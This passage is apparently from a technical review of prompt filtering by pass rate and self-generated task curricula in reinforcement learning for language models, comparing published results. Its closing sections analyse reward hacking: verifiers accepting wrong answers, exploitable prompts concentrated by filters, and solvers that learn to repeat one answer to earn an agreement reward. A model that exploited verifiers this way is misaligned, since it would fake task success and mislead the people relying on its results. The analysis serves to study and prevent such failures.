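Yu and colleagues saw the share of prompts whose 16 answers were all right rise throughout training, which left fewer useful prompts in each batch of 512. If the answers are all right for 30% of prompts and all wrong for 20%, an unfiltered batch has 256 useful prompts. Getting 512 useful ones means sampling answers to about 1,024 prompts, or 16,384 answers instead of 8,192.

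They trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. They added their changes to GRPO one after another:

| Version | AIME 2024, average of 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| + Penalize overlong answers gradually | 41 |
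| + Weight every token equally, not every answer | 42 |
| + Dynamic sampling | 50 |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, 8 points, but it was added last, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would improve plain GRPO. Eight points on AIME is also only 2.4 problems. Averaging over 32 attempts reduces the noise from sampling answers, but not the noise from having so few problems or from differences between training runs.

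The filtered run in this comparison also used more attempts per update. A silent group adds nothing to the gradient, and DAPO has no drift penalty, so 1,024 unfiltered prompts would push the weights in the same direction as the 512 useful ones among them. The unfiltered gradient would be half as long because it averages over twice as many prompts, but the optimizer (AdamW) largely cancels a constant difference in length. Dynamic sampling therefore works much like increasing the batch size as silent groups become more common. Yu and colleagues don't compare it with an unfiltered run that has the same number of attempts, so some of the 8 points may come from the extra sampling.

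A later comparison found a much smaller difference. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective*, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 41.2 on seven mathematics benchmarks with DAPO and 40.0 with GRPO. The two methods scored the same on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. DAPO combines several changes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, but it gives little reason to expect a gain of 8 points elsewhere.

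### Narrower bands

Bae and colleagues tested whether it helps to drop prompts with pass rates near 0 or 1, as well as those at exactly 0 or 1. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 1,107 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, then trained it with GRPO for 256 steps. The first two columns of scores come from their paper and cover five mathematics benchmarks. The last column is the mean of the four benchmarks other than AIME.

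| Filter | Average of five | AIME | Average without AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.2 | 0.0 | 25.2 |
| None | 26.3 | 3.3 | 32.1 |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3 | 3.3 | 34.4 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4 | 13.3 | 32.2 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 | 10.0 | 34.8 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 | 6.6 | 35.9 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 | 6.6 | 35.7 |
| Six one-sided filters | 23.8 to 25.9 | 0.0 to 3.3 | 29.5 to 32.5 |
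| Best filter applied before training | 28.4 | 6.6 | 33.9 |

The published averages rise steadily as the band narrows, up to 0.3 to 0.7. This pattern depends heavily on AIME, where one problem is worth 3.3 points, which moves the five-benchmark average by 0.7. The model trained without a filter solved one AIME problem and the model trained with the 0.1 to 0.9 band solved four, but the two were almost equal on the other four benchmarks. The published average of 27.3 for dropping only the extremes seems to be a mistake, because the five benchmark scores average 28.1.

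Even excluding AIME, the two narrowest bands beat no filter by almost 4 points on the other four benchmarks. On MATH500, which has five difficulty levels, the 0.3 to 0.7 band gained nearly 8 points at levels 3 and 4. It gained only 1.5 points at the hardest level and lost 4.7 at the easiest, but that loss amounts to just two problems.

The results for one-sided filters are harder to explain. Three filters set only a lower limit on the pass rate, three set only an upper limit, and all six did worse than no filter. Dropping only the prompts with no right answers lowered the average by 1.4 points, and dropping only those with no wrong answers lowered it by 2.1, yet dropping both raised it. Bae and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model needs a balance of successes to reinforce and failures to penalize. But a group with no right answers gives GRPO no training signal about correctness,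 so replacing it should do no harm. Each setting has only one published result, and differences of 1 or 2 points may be noise.

The reward may also have made filtering more helpful here than it would be with a reward for correctness alone. A right answer earns 1 point, and any answer can earn up to 1 more for format and up to 1 for staying in English, but the filter uses only correctness. Suppose all 16 answers are wrong, 15 of them earn 2.0 for format and language, and the other earns 1.9 because of a few foreign words. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the last answer gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as a single wrong answer among 15 right ones. Without a filter, groups whose answers are all right or all wrong can therefore cause large updates that have nothing to do with mathematics.

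With Qwen2.5-7B, the 0.3 to 0.7 band again helped, raising the average from 39.6 without a filter to 41.8. Dropping only the extremes made almost no difference, with an average of 39.9. The abstract's claim of gains of up to 12% appears to refer to AMC, another competition, where the score rose from 34.9 before reinforcement learning to 47.0. The gain on AMC over GRPO without a filter was 4.8 points.

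### Filtering once, before training

An alternative that takes less compute is to measure difficulty once and keep the same prompts throughout training. Bae and colleagues tried this by keeping prompts with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8, estimated with either the model they were about to train or a stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training on prompts selected with the stronger model led to an average of 28.4, compared with 26.3 when the model's own initial pass rates were used. The latter result was no better than training without a filter.

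They also measured how hard the online-filtered batches were for several fixed models. The batches became harder over time for all of them, while the model in training kept succeeding on about half of its attempts. The batches were easier for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct than for the initial model, but harder than for the final model. Its pass rates may therefore have resembled those of the model partway through training, which would make them a better guide than the initial model's pass rates.

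*DuraS2ST* (2026) applied a one-time filter to speech translation prompts. The initial model attempted each prompt eight times. The filter dropped prompts whose rewards hardly varied, kept all prompts of medium difficulty and added a few easy ones. During GRPO, the reward rose faster and levelled off higher on the filtered prompts than on the original prompts, with the same number of attempts.

This comparison seems to favor the filtered run. The filter used eight attempts per candidate prompt before the two GRPO runs began, apparently in addition to their equal budgets. The filtered set also leaves out the hard prompts, so if each curve shows the average reward on that run's own training prompts, the filtered curve would be higher even if both models were equally good.

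### Prompts that pass the filter by luck

Because the program only estimates pass rates, some prompts enter the band by chance. The table shows how often a prompt enters the batch with 16 attempts:

| True pass rate | Above 0 and below 1 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 20% | 97% | 20% | 2.6% |
| 30% | 99.7% | 55% | 17% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 92% | 55% |

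A prompt with a true pass rate of 20% produces 3.2 right answers in 16 attempts on average, too few for the filter's 0.3 to 0.7 band. But about 20% of the time it produces at least five, which is enough to pass the filter. These groups contain 5.6 right answers on average, so the prompt appears to have a pass rate of 35%. If a dataset has three such prompts for every prompt with a true pass rate of 50%, the harder prompts will make up about 40% of the groups that the filter accepts.

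The program then trains on the same lucky attempts that got the prompt through the filter. This does little harm for a prompt that the model sometimes solves properly. The filter depends only on how many answers in the group are right, so it changes only the prompt's weight, and on average the update still points from the model's typical failures towards its typical successes.

Luck matters more when the model gets right answers by guessing. A model that guesses on five-option questions also has a pass rate of 20%, so about one group in five will pass the filter, and each of those groups will contain at least five lucky guesses. A faulty verifier can also put a prompt in the band by accepting wrong answers. Yu and colleagues rewrote their problems so that every answer is a whole number, which makes them easy to check and lucky guesses rare.

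One remedy is to use the first group only for the filter and sample a second group for training. The second group would have its usual share of right answers, but each accepted prompt would need 32 attempts instead of 16.

### What the discarded attempts cost

Narrow bands reject good prompts as well as bad ones. A prompt with a true pass rate of 50% will have a measured pass rate outside the 0.4 to 0.6 band 45% of the time. If every prompt in a dataset were like this, filling a batch of 256 attempts would require generating about 470. Real datasets have many prompts at the extremes, so they require more.

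In Bae and colleagues' experiments, keeping only prompts with pass rates between 0.4 and 0.6 produced the best validation score. This filter overtook the peak of unfiltered GRPO in fewer than half as many steps, but its steps required so many extra attempts that training took longer overall. Moderate bands overtook unfiltered GRPO in both fewer steps and less time.

Yu and colleagues say that dynamic sampling hardly affected total training time, because the model needed fewer steps. They also argue that extra attempts add little time per step when the system has to wait for the longest answers. This works best if the program samples enough extra prompts at the start to fill the batch. Otherwise, it has to begin another round and wait for the longest answers again. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that dynamic sampling requires more computation,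 although it improves the gradients.

Running attempts in parallel can hide the delay caused by discarded groups, but it does not reduce the computation used to generate them.

A program can save some of this work by making a few attempts first. Suppose it samples four answers to each prompt and adds 12 more only if the first four include both right and wrong ones:

| True pass rate | Attempts per prompt | Chance of keeping the prompt | Kept groups per 100 attempts, with screening | Kept groups per 100 attempts, without |
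|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 4.5 | 3.9% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 14.5 | 87.5% | 6.0 | 6.2 |

For prompts that the model never or always solves, this saves three quarters of the attempts. For the others, it produces about as many useful groups per attempt as sampling all 16 at once. Its value therefore depends on how many prompts in the dataset the model never or always solves. It also makes very hard prompts rarer in the batch, because a prompt with a 1% pass rate has a 3.9% chance of getting in instead of 14.9%.

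The narrow bands also discard groups that could contribute to training. A group with 3 right answers in 16 has a GRPO factor of 0.39, compared with 0.5 for an evenly split group, but the 0.3 to 0.7 band discards it after the model has generated all 16 attempts. A larger batch could include that group. Bae and colleagues compare filters at the same batch size, which lets the narrow bands use more attempts. Their results therefore don't show whether a narrow band beats a larger batch of all the mixed groups from the same number of attempts.

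### Predicting difficulty before sampling

Several newer methods try to skip uninformative prompts before the model attempts them. *Act Only When It Pays* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called GRESO. Zheng and colleagues found that a prompt that was uninformative in one pass through the dataset was likely to stay uninformative in the next few. GRESO therefore uses a prompt's past rewards to set the probability of skipping it. Because the skipping is random, a prompt that was too hard can return to the batch once the model has improved. Zheng and colleagues report that GRESO saves training time without reducing accuracy.

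Past results identify impossible prompts more reliably than hard ones. If a prompt has a true pass rate of 5%, all 16 attempts in a round fail 44% of the time, and this happens in two consecutive rounds 19% of the time. At a pass rate of 1%, it happens in two consecutive rounds 72% of the time, although the model could still learn from an occasional success. A rule that skips prompts with no past successes will therefore skip many of these hard but solvable prompts.

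*ThinkPrior* points out that GRESO can't predict anything until it has collected some rewards, so early training still includes useless attempts. The same applies to MoPPS, which keeps a running probability distribution over each prompt's success rate. *ThinkPrior* proposes starting with an estimate of difficulty that requires no attempts by the model being trained.

*Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) introduces GPS, a method that uses a small separate model to predict which prompts will be useful. GPS performed about as well as dynamic sampling with 31 to 34% of the attempts. It trains on every attempt it samples, so if both methods took the same number of training steps, dynamic sampling discarded about two thirds of its attempts. This is the clearest measurement of how many attempts filtering after sampling can waste. The similar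 performance also suggests that the benefit of filtering comes from the choice of prompts, not from the extra attempts.

Predictions used to fill large batches mainly need to be right on average, even if they are inaccurate for some prompts. *CERO* (2026) predicts how much the rewards for a prompt will vary, then compares the prediction with the rewards of eight later attempts. Across 32,000 groups, sorted into seven bins by predicted variance, the bins' average predictions and average outcomes had a correlation of 0.971. Averaging over so many groups removes most of the noise, so predictions for single prompts must be less reliable than this figure suggests.

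An agent's attempt can involve dozens of steps, so stopping early can also save work. *Selective Rollout* (2026) proposes stopping a whole group of attempts partway through when they seem likely to all receive the same reward, which it predicts from how much the attempts disagree so far. The agent still has to begin every attempt, but it doesn't have to finish those in the stopped groups.

### Setting the order or the target

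A curriculum can also control difficulty for the whole dataset instead of accepting or rejecting one prompt at a time. The simplest version uses a fixed order from easy to hard. Bae and colleagues say that Kimi k1.5, a 2025 reasoning model, uses a static curriculum of this kind, with problems at fixed difficulty levels.

They also tested a fixed order by sorting the prompts from their offline filters by difficulty. This lowered the average from 28.4 to 27.8 with the stronger model's estimates and raised it from 26.3 to 26.7 with the initial model's. Ordering therefore made no clear difference once the filter had removed the easiest and hardest prompts. A fixed order also assumes that the model will improve at the expected speed.

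According to *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026), AdaRFT moves a target difficulty up or down during training in response to the model's rewards. If the model starts to solve most of its problems, AdaRFT raises the target and draws harder ones. The model doesn't have to make any extra attempts, but every problem needs a difficulty rating in advance. A problem that is hard for people but easy for the model, or the reverse, will have a misleading rating.

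The other method, Self-Evolving Curriculum, treats the choice of difficulty as a bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find out which of several slot machines pays best. Each difficulty level corresponds to a machine. The program mostly picks levels that have recently been useful for training, and sometimes tries the others in case they have become more useful. Because it pools the results of all prompts at the same level, it needs far less data than a separate estimate for every prompt, but it can't distinguish useful prompts from useless ones within a level.

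### Use in a production model

*HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), a technical report by the Korean company NAVER Cloud, describes a reasoning model trained with both an offline and an online filter. Before training, the offline filter removes prompts that have a pass rate of exactly 0 or 1 over several attempts by the initial model. During training, the online filter discards any group of answers to a prompt that are all right or all wrong. Extra prompts are sampled in parallel to replace the discarded groups, which the report says can reduce or completely hide the delay from replacing them.

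NAVER Cloud used both filters because a prompt that is hard at the start of training can become easy later. Its report says online filtering brought substantial further benefits after offline filtering, but gives no scores. The report is not independent evidence for Bae and colleagues' method, because several of them worked at NAVER Cloud and the report cites their analysis. It does show that the method was practical enough for a large training run. NAVER Cloud used only the widest band, although Bae and colleagues had found narrower ones more effective.

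### Prompts outside the band

Filtering prompts by pass rate changes the training objective as well as the speed of training. *Prompts Live on an Arc* notes that prompt selection in general can change the objective even if the advantage formula stays the same. With a band of 0.3 to 0.7, a prompt usually drops out once the model solves it more than 70% of the time, so training no longer directly rewards the model for solving it reliably. The model may still improve on such prompts through practice on others, and a prompt can return if its pass rate falls.

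A filter can also remove hard prompts that would teach the model something new. A prompt with a pass rate of 5% almost never falls in the 0.3 to 0.7 band, although 56% of its groups contain at least one right answer. Training on those rare successes might increase the number of problems the model can solve at least once in many attempts. Bae and colleagues report only single-attempt accuracy, so their experiments don't show whether narrow bands reduce that number.

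*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares its method, AERO, with simply dropping silent groups, using 16 attempts per prompt. The simple filter was less efficient and scored lower, both in average accuracy over eight attempts and in the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts. These results do not show that the filter was worse than no filter.

The same study also tried to learn from groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed, instead of dropping them. It added a Bayesian prior, which treats a pass rate of 0 or 1 in a small group as weak evidence. For example, a prior worth one earlier success and one earlier failure would turn eight failures into an estimated pass rate of 10% instead of 0%. Each failure then scores slightly below the estimate, so the update pushes its probability down.

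GRPO with such a prior scored higher than ordinary GRPO on both measures, and its gradients were about 1.5 times as large. But MaxRL worked better when it ignored groups with no successes. The two methods weight their answers differently, so whether these groups help or hurt may depend on the training rule. Even with a prior, a group of failures only shows the model what to avoid, so a prompt it never solves may still need a hint.

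## Curricula that generate their own tasks

Filtering works only while the dataset contains prompts of suitable difficulty. Some curricula therefore have a language model write new tasks during training. Unlike most tasks in a fixed dataset, these come without a stored answer or any assurance that they make sense, so the curriculum must also determine whether each task is possible and what counts as success.

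In some of these systems, the task writer is also trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on how often the model solves the writer's tasks. Misleading pass rates do more damage here than in a filter, because a filter occasionally admits a bad prompt by chance, while a task writer rewarded for bad prompts learns to produce more of them.

### Failed web tasks as seeds

An early system of this kind for web agents was *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The agent first imitated human demonstrations from WebArena-Lite, a smaller, human-checked version of WebArena with 1,186 training examples. It then went through eight phases of reinforcement learning, each with these steps:

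1. GPT-4o reads instructions that the agent has failed to carry out and writes new ones on similar subjects.
2. A critic, a network that predicts the agent's chance of success from the opening page, scores each new instruction. The program keeps those with scores between 0.05 and 0.75.
3. GPT-4o removes instructions that the website can't support, such as a request for live traffic on the map site. Steps 1 to 3 repeat until there are 500 instructions.
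4. The agent attempts them. A judge called the outcome model reads the instruction, the agent's actions and the final page, and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
5. The program updates the agent and the critic on these attempts and on some earlier successes. The instructions that the agent failed become seeds for later phases.

The agent attempts every new instruction from the beginning, whereas relabeling would give a new goal to a trajectory it had already produced. One new instruction restated a failed request about best-selling products and removed an ambiguity by specifying a yearly interval. A penalty keeps the agent close to its version from the previous phase so that training on new tasks doesn't erase old skills.

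The table shows the percentage of WebArena-Lite's 165 test tasks that each agent completed. DigiRL is an earlier method that also learns from fresh attempts, but on a fixed set of tasks.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | GLM-4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Imitation only | 20.6 | 22.4 |
| Imitation, then DigiRL | 30.3 | 31.5 |
| Imitation, then WebRL | 42.4 | 43.0 |

With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between DigiRL and WebRL is 20 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model at the time, completed 17.6% of the tasks without further training.

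To test the curriculum, Qi and colleagues ran WebRL with only the instructions from the first phase. The agent improved more slowly and finished only slightly above DigiRL, so most of WebRL's lead depended on the new tasks. DigiRL also improved considerably with the curriculum, though it stayed below WebRL. The full system was trained on up to 4,000 different instructions over eight phases, while the version without the curriculum was trained on the same 500 throughout, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of adjusting the difficulty from the benefit of more varied tasks.

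The outcome model agreed with human labels on 79.4% of 100 attempts, compared with 70.5 to 73.3% for judges that used GPT-4. WebArena-Lite has its own check for each test task, so these errors don't inflate the test scores. They affect the curriculum because the critic is trained on the outcome model's judgments, including its false accepts. But WebRL never updates GPT-4o's weights, so GPT-4o can't learn to write tasks that exploit the outcome model.

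Later work on web agents has mostly changed where the tasks and experience come from. According to *WebSynthesis* (2025), the PAE method has the agent propose its own web tasks and uses a vision-language model as the judge. In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) use no outcome-based task generator and train directly on whether each task succeeds. They also found that the initial imitation stage was important. *OpenWebRL* (2026) moves training to live websites and uses small models that can see the page. *DynaWeb* (2026) avoids live websites by training a second model to predict the page that follows each action. A model also judges whether the task succeeded, so errors in either model can reward actions that would fail on the real site. DynaWeb limits this risk by mixing in real expert trajectories.

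*Explorer-Zero* (2026) also trains the task writer. The writer proposes a long task, the current agent attempts it eight times, and the writer's reward depends on the pass rate. The agent is rewarded separately for subtasks, which makes its reward less sparse. If the program can't verify a task's completion, the writer gets no reward and the agent doesn't train on the task.

### Rewarding the task writer

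In this arrangement, a proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model for both roles, and its tasks involve short Python programs. In one type of task, the proposer writes a program and an input, and the solver must predict the output that Python gives when it runs the program. In the other two types, the solver must find an input that gives a stated output, or write a program that fits examples. Because Python supplies the answers, the system needs no human-written ones.

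*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has no such executor. Its proposer and solver begin as copies of the same model and train separately on mathematics. The solver answers each new question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the stored answer. The "pass rate" is therefore the share of answers that match the most common one, whether or not it is right.

If p is the estimated pass rate, the proposers' rewards are:

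- Absolute Zero: 0 if p is 0 or 1, and 1 − p otherwise
- R-Zero: 1 − 2 × |p − ½|, less a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch

| Estimated pass rate | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| R-Zero, before the penalty | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

R-Zero's estimate can't reach 0, because the most common answer always matches itself. If all ten answers differ, the estimate is 0.1 and the question still gets a reward of 0.2.

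Absolute Zero's reward is highest for tasks that the solver barely manages, but such tasks often earn nothing because every attempt fails. With n attempts at a task whose true pass rate is p, the average reward is:

average reward = (1 − p) − (1 − p)^n

The second term removes the cases where no attempt succeeds. With eight attempts, the average reward peaks at 0.65, when the true pass rate is about 26%. The reward therefore favors harder tasks than R-Zero's does.

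Huang and colleagues justify their reward's peak at a 50% pass rate with the lower bound from Bae and colleagues, but that bound fails at exactly 50%. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that a reward with the same peak reduced final validation accuracy by 2% in Absolute Zero's setting. The peak at 50% is therefore probably not the main reason for R-Zero's gains.

Absolute Zero trained two 7-billion-parameter models only on code tasks, yet their average mathematics scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. A Llama model trained the same way sometimes produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning. R-Zero raised the average of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.9. With questions from an untrained proposer, the average reached only 45.0, so training the proposer contributed most of the gain. Training the proposer mattered less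 for Qwen3-8B-Base, whose average rose from 48.6 to 52.1 with the untrained proposer and to 53.7 with the trained one.

### A pass rate of one half from a useless task

The proposer's reward depends on how the solver's answers divide, not on the reason they divide. A problem at the edge of the solver's ability can have a pass rate of 50%, but so can these tasks:

| Fault | Example | Why about half the answers pass |
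|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | How many even numbers are there between 2 and 10? | Some answers count 2 and 10, which gives 5, and others don't, which gives 3 |
| Noisy answer | Predict the output of a program that prints 0 or 1 at random | The stored output is one of the two, and the solver's guesses are split between them |
| Outcome close to chance | Predict whether a number is even after hundreds of rounds of multiplying it and taking remainders | The solver can't follow the calculation, so it guesses |

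Suppose R-Zero's solver guesses at random between two possible answers. Among ten guesses, the more common answer appears about 6.2 times on average, so the average reward for the question is 0.75 before the penalty. R-Zero trains the solver only on questions where 3 to 7 answers agree. About 89% of such questions would pass that filter, and half of their stored answers would be wrong.

Absolute Zero would store the right answer to the last example in the table because Python can do the calculation, but a right answer doesn't guarantee that the solver can learn anything from the task. A solver that guesses has a pass rate of 50%, so the proposer would still earn about 0.5 on average, not far below the maximum of 0.65.

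### Falling label accuracy and collapse

Huang and colleagues measured how often R-Zero's majority vote was right by comparing it with GPT-4o's answers and, in a separate check, with Gemini's. The last column gives the 4-billion-parameter solver's average score on the mathematics benchmarks.

| Rounds completed | Labels matching GPT-4o | Labels matching Gemini | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
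| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | — | 42.2% | 46.5 |

They attribute the fall to harder questions, noting that the solver from the first round matched GPT-4o on 59% of the first round's questions but only 47% of the third's. However, the same drop would appear if the questions had become more ambiguous, because GPT-4o and the solver might interpret them differently. The untrained base model's scores on the three sets of questions were 48%, 52.5% and 44%, which also don't show a steady rise in difficulty.

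Wrong labels don't fully explain the drop in the fourth round. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels matched Gemini's, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 48.8% of its labels matched. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on a model's own output may also reduce its diversity or amplify its biases. When one model played both roles, the labels were less accurate from the start and performance peaked after a single round.

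*VisPlay* (2025) found a similar drop in label accuracy in a system that writes questions about images. The estimated accuracy fell from 72% to 61% over successive rounds, though the solver continued to improve.

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of bad tasks from the effect of a bad reward. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote Python programs and, as the solver, predicted their output. In some runs, a gate admitted a program to the training data only if it ran without error and gave the same output twice. In others, any parseable program entered the data. The solver's reward was based either on matching the real output or on the share of its 16 answers that agreed with one another.

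Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny arithmetic language where every valid program outputs exactly one whole number. The table shows accuracy on test problems, given as a range when two runs used different rewards for the proposer.

| Gate | Solver's reward | Python | Arithmetic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | — | 14% | 53% |
| On | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
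| Off | Real output | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

Without the gate, the Python proposer produced programs whose output depended on random ordering, how decimals were displayed, or side effects. Even a solver rewarded for the real output then collapsed. This didn't happen in the arithmetic language, where such programs can't exist. An uninformative reward alone should have left accuracy near 14%, so the solver must also have learned something harmful from the ambiguous programs.

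Rewarding the solver for agreement led to a different failure. The solver learned to give the same answer every time, which earned the full reward even when the answer was wrong. This collapse was faster when the proposer's reward used the real outputs instead of outputs the proposer had claimed. Pu and colleagues suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver to settle on one answer.

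They conclude that the gate matters more than the reward. Their experiment may overstate the gate's importance for Absolute Zero, because they describe the proposer's reward as 1 minus the pass rate, with no exception for tasks that are never solved. A broken task could then earn the full reward, whereas in Absolute Zero it earns nothing.

Another experiment used the agreement reward and let a share of the faulty programs through the gate. With 5% admitted, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed. With 20% admitted, test accuracy was still 65.1%. With 40% admitted, it was 0.4%, but the average over a broader set of tests was still slightly above its starting value, so that average alone would not have shown the collapse.

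In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate closed for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of faulty programs. By step 450, accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% for the fully gated run. Yet admitting 5% from the start had done almost no harm, which suggests that results may vary considerably from run to run.

Even the fully gated system eventually stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool, so the solver ran out of new problems. Pu and colleagues recommend adding outside tasks at intervals rather than loosening the gate.

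### Checks, documents and human-written problems

Executable checks give exact answers and remove broken tasks, but only where a program can decide the outcome. They can also miss noise. A program that prints 0 or 1 at random has an even chance of passing Pu and colleagues' check, which requires two runs to agree. More runs would catch it, but no number of runs would exclude a deterministic calculation that the solver can't follow.

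Outside documents can supply answers when a task has no code to run. In *SPICE* (2025), the proposer reads a passage, writes a question and takes the answer from the text, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage. *WIST* (2026) does the same with web documents and penalizes malformed or unverifiable questions. Because the proposer has information that the solver lacks, the label doesn't depend on the solver's vote. Both systems still reward a pass rate near 50%. A question about an obscure date could earn that reward if the solver guesses, and a question that relies on its passage could be ambiguous without it. SPICE's validity check covers format, but not whether the question has a single answer.

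Diversity terms discourage the proposer from repeating one successful trick. R-Zero groups questions with similar wording and penalizes each question in proportion to its group's share of the batch. Without this penalty, the average mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 45.8. *Agent0* (2025) also groups tasks by wording, and it rewards tasks that lead the solver to use a tool. Grouping by wording doesn't prevent a proposer from asking many ambiguous questions in different words. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for disagreement among several versions of the solver, but an ambiguous question could also earn this reward if the versions interpret it differently.

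A clearly stated task can also be artificially difficult. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, describe proposers that write needlessly complicated theorems of little general use. They prove that a proposer and prover can expand the set of proved theorems exponentially if the theorems are well connected, with each one leading to others nearby. They propose measuring diversity by these connections rather than by wording, to steer the proposer away from contrived theorems.

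A fixed set of human-written problems gives the proposer a goal beyond making the solver fail half the time. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) starts with hard problems that people want solved. The proposer takes one that the solver hasn't solved and writes a related problem, and a third role, the guide, scores its quality. Removing either the unsolved problems or the guide made the proposer collapse to degenerate problems that didn't help with the original set. The study also found that the proposer can lose its signal when the solver's answers become too uniform, because a problem whose answers are all the same has a pass rate of 0 or 1.

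*D²Evo* (2026) selects real problems that are moderately difficult for the current solver and gives them to the question writer as examples. It still labels the new questions by majority vote, so the real problems influence the new questions' subject and style but don't correct their answers.

*CompassPlay* (2026) uses outside problems in the reward itself. Two tasks with the same pass rate can change the solver in different ways, so the proposer earns more for tasks whose gradient points in the same direction as the gradient on a reference set. For a small update, the effect on the reference problems is approximately:

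change in average score = learning rate × (gradient of the new task · gradient of the reference set)

The dot is the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. A task that requires guessing a random output should give a gradient with no consistent relation to the gradient from the reference problems, so the proposer would receive little reward for it on average, even at a pass rate of exactly 50%. The proposer can still neglect any skill that the reference set doesn't cover.

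A model can also train on human-written problems after the self-generated ones. Huang and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model with R-Zero and then on a labelled mathematics dataset, and it scored 2.35 points higher than when trained on the labelled data alone. Mixing the two kinds of data from the start worked better than using either alone, but not as well as training on them in sequence.

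## How difficulty selection interacts with faulty verifiers

Because pass rates include false accepts, a difficulty filter can't distinguish a problem the model is learning to solve from one where the verifier sometimes accepts its wrong answers. Both have intermediate pass rates, so the filter keeps both and removes the many prompts that the model always or never passes.

### How a filter concentrates exploitable prompts

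In a hypothetical set of 1,000 prompts, the model never passes 500, always passes 300, and correctly solves another 150 some of the time. The last 50 have no valid solution, but the verifier accepts 40% of the model's attempts at them. A filter that drops prompts with pass rates of 0 or 1 removes 800 prompts. The 50 unsolvable prompts then make up 25% of the remaining set, up from 5%.

The exact share depends on the band. Suppose the 150 honest prompts have pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the program estimates each pass rate from 16 attempts:

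| Pass rates kept | Honest prompts kept | Exploitable prompts kept | Exploitable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 132 | 50 | 27% |
| Above 0, up to 0.5 | 71 | 43 | 38% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 62 | 41 | 40% |

The band in the third row comes from *ReNCE* (2026), a training method that worked better with this band than when it dropped only the extremes.

Narrow bands give these 50 prompts a larger share of the training data because their 40% pass rate is near the middle. If the verifier accepted only 5% of the attempts instead, the 0.3 to 0.7 band would drop nearly every group, while the widest filter would keep more than half. A narrow band may therefore stop the model from learning a rare exploit but give more weight to one that is already common.

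Filtering can raise exploitable prompts' share of the batch without raising their share of the gradient. In GRPO, groups whose samples all pass or all fail contribute nothing to the reward signal, so even without a filter, exploitable prompts supply about a quarter of the groups that do contribute. Dropping only the groups that don't contribute leaves that proportion unchanged and fits about five times as many contributing groups into each update, from exploitable and other prompts alike. Keeping only prompts within a narrow band of pass rates also changes the proportion.

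Middling pass rates also affect how fast wrong answers displace right ones on the same prompt. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse plain policy-gradient training with a verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the probability that it accepts an answer and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Then:

rate of change of log(q ÷ (1 − q)) = p(1 − p) × [(h − g) · (g − n) + q × |h − g|²]

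Here h, g and n are the mean score vectors of accepted wrong answers, right answers and rejected answers. The first term in the brackets is positive if the parameter update that favours right answers over rejected ones also favours accepted wrong answers over right ones. The second term is never negative, and it grows as wrong answers make up a larger share of accepted answers. If the sum is positive, accepted wrong answers become more likely relative to right ones.

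The factor p(1 − p) is the learnability score that LILO uses to select questions. Moya and colleagues derive the formula for a whole set of prompts, but it also holds for a single prompt with both kinds of accepted answer. If the bracket is the same size for every prompt, the balance shifts fastest at a pass rate of 50%. Selecting for learnability would then also select the prompts where an exploit can take over fastest.

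### When an exploit looks like mastery

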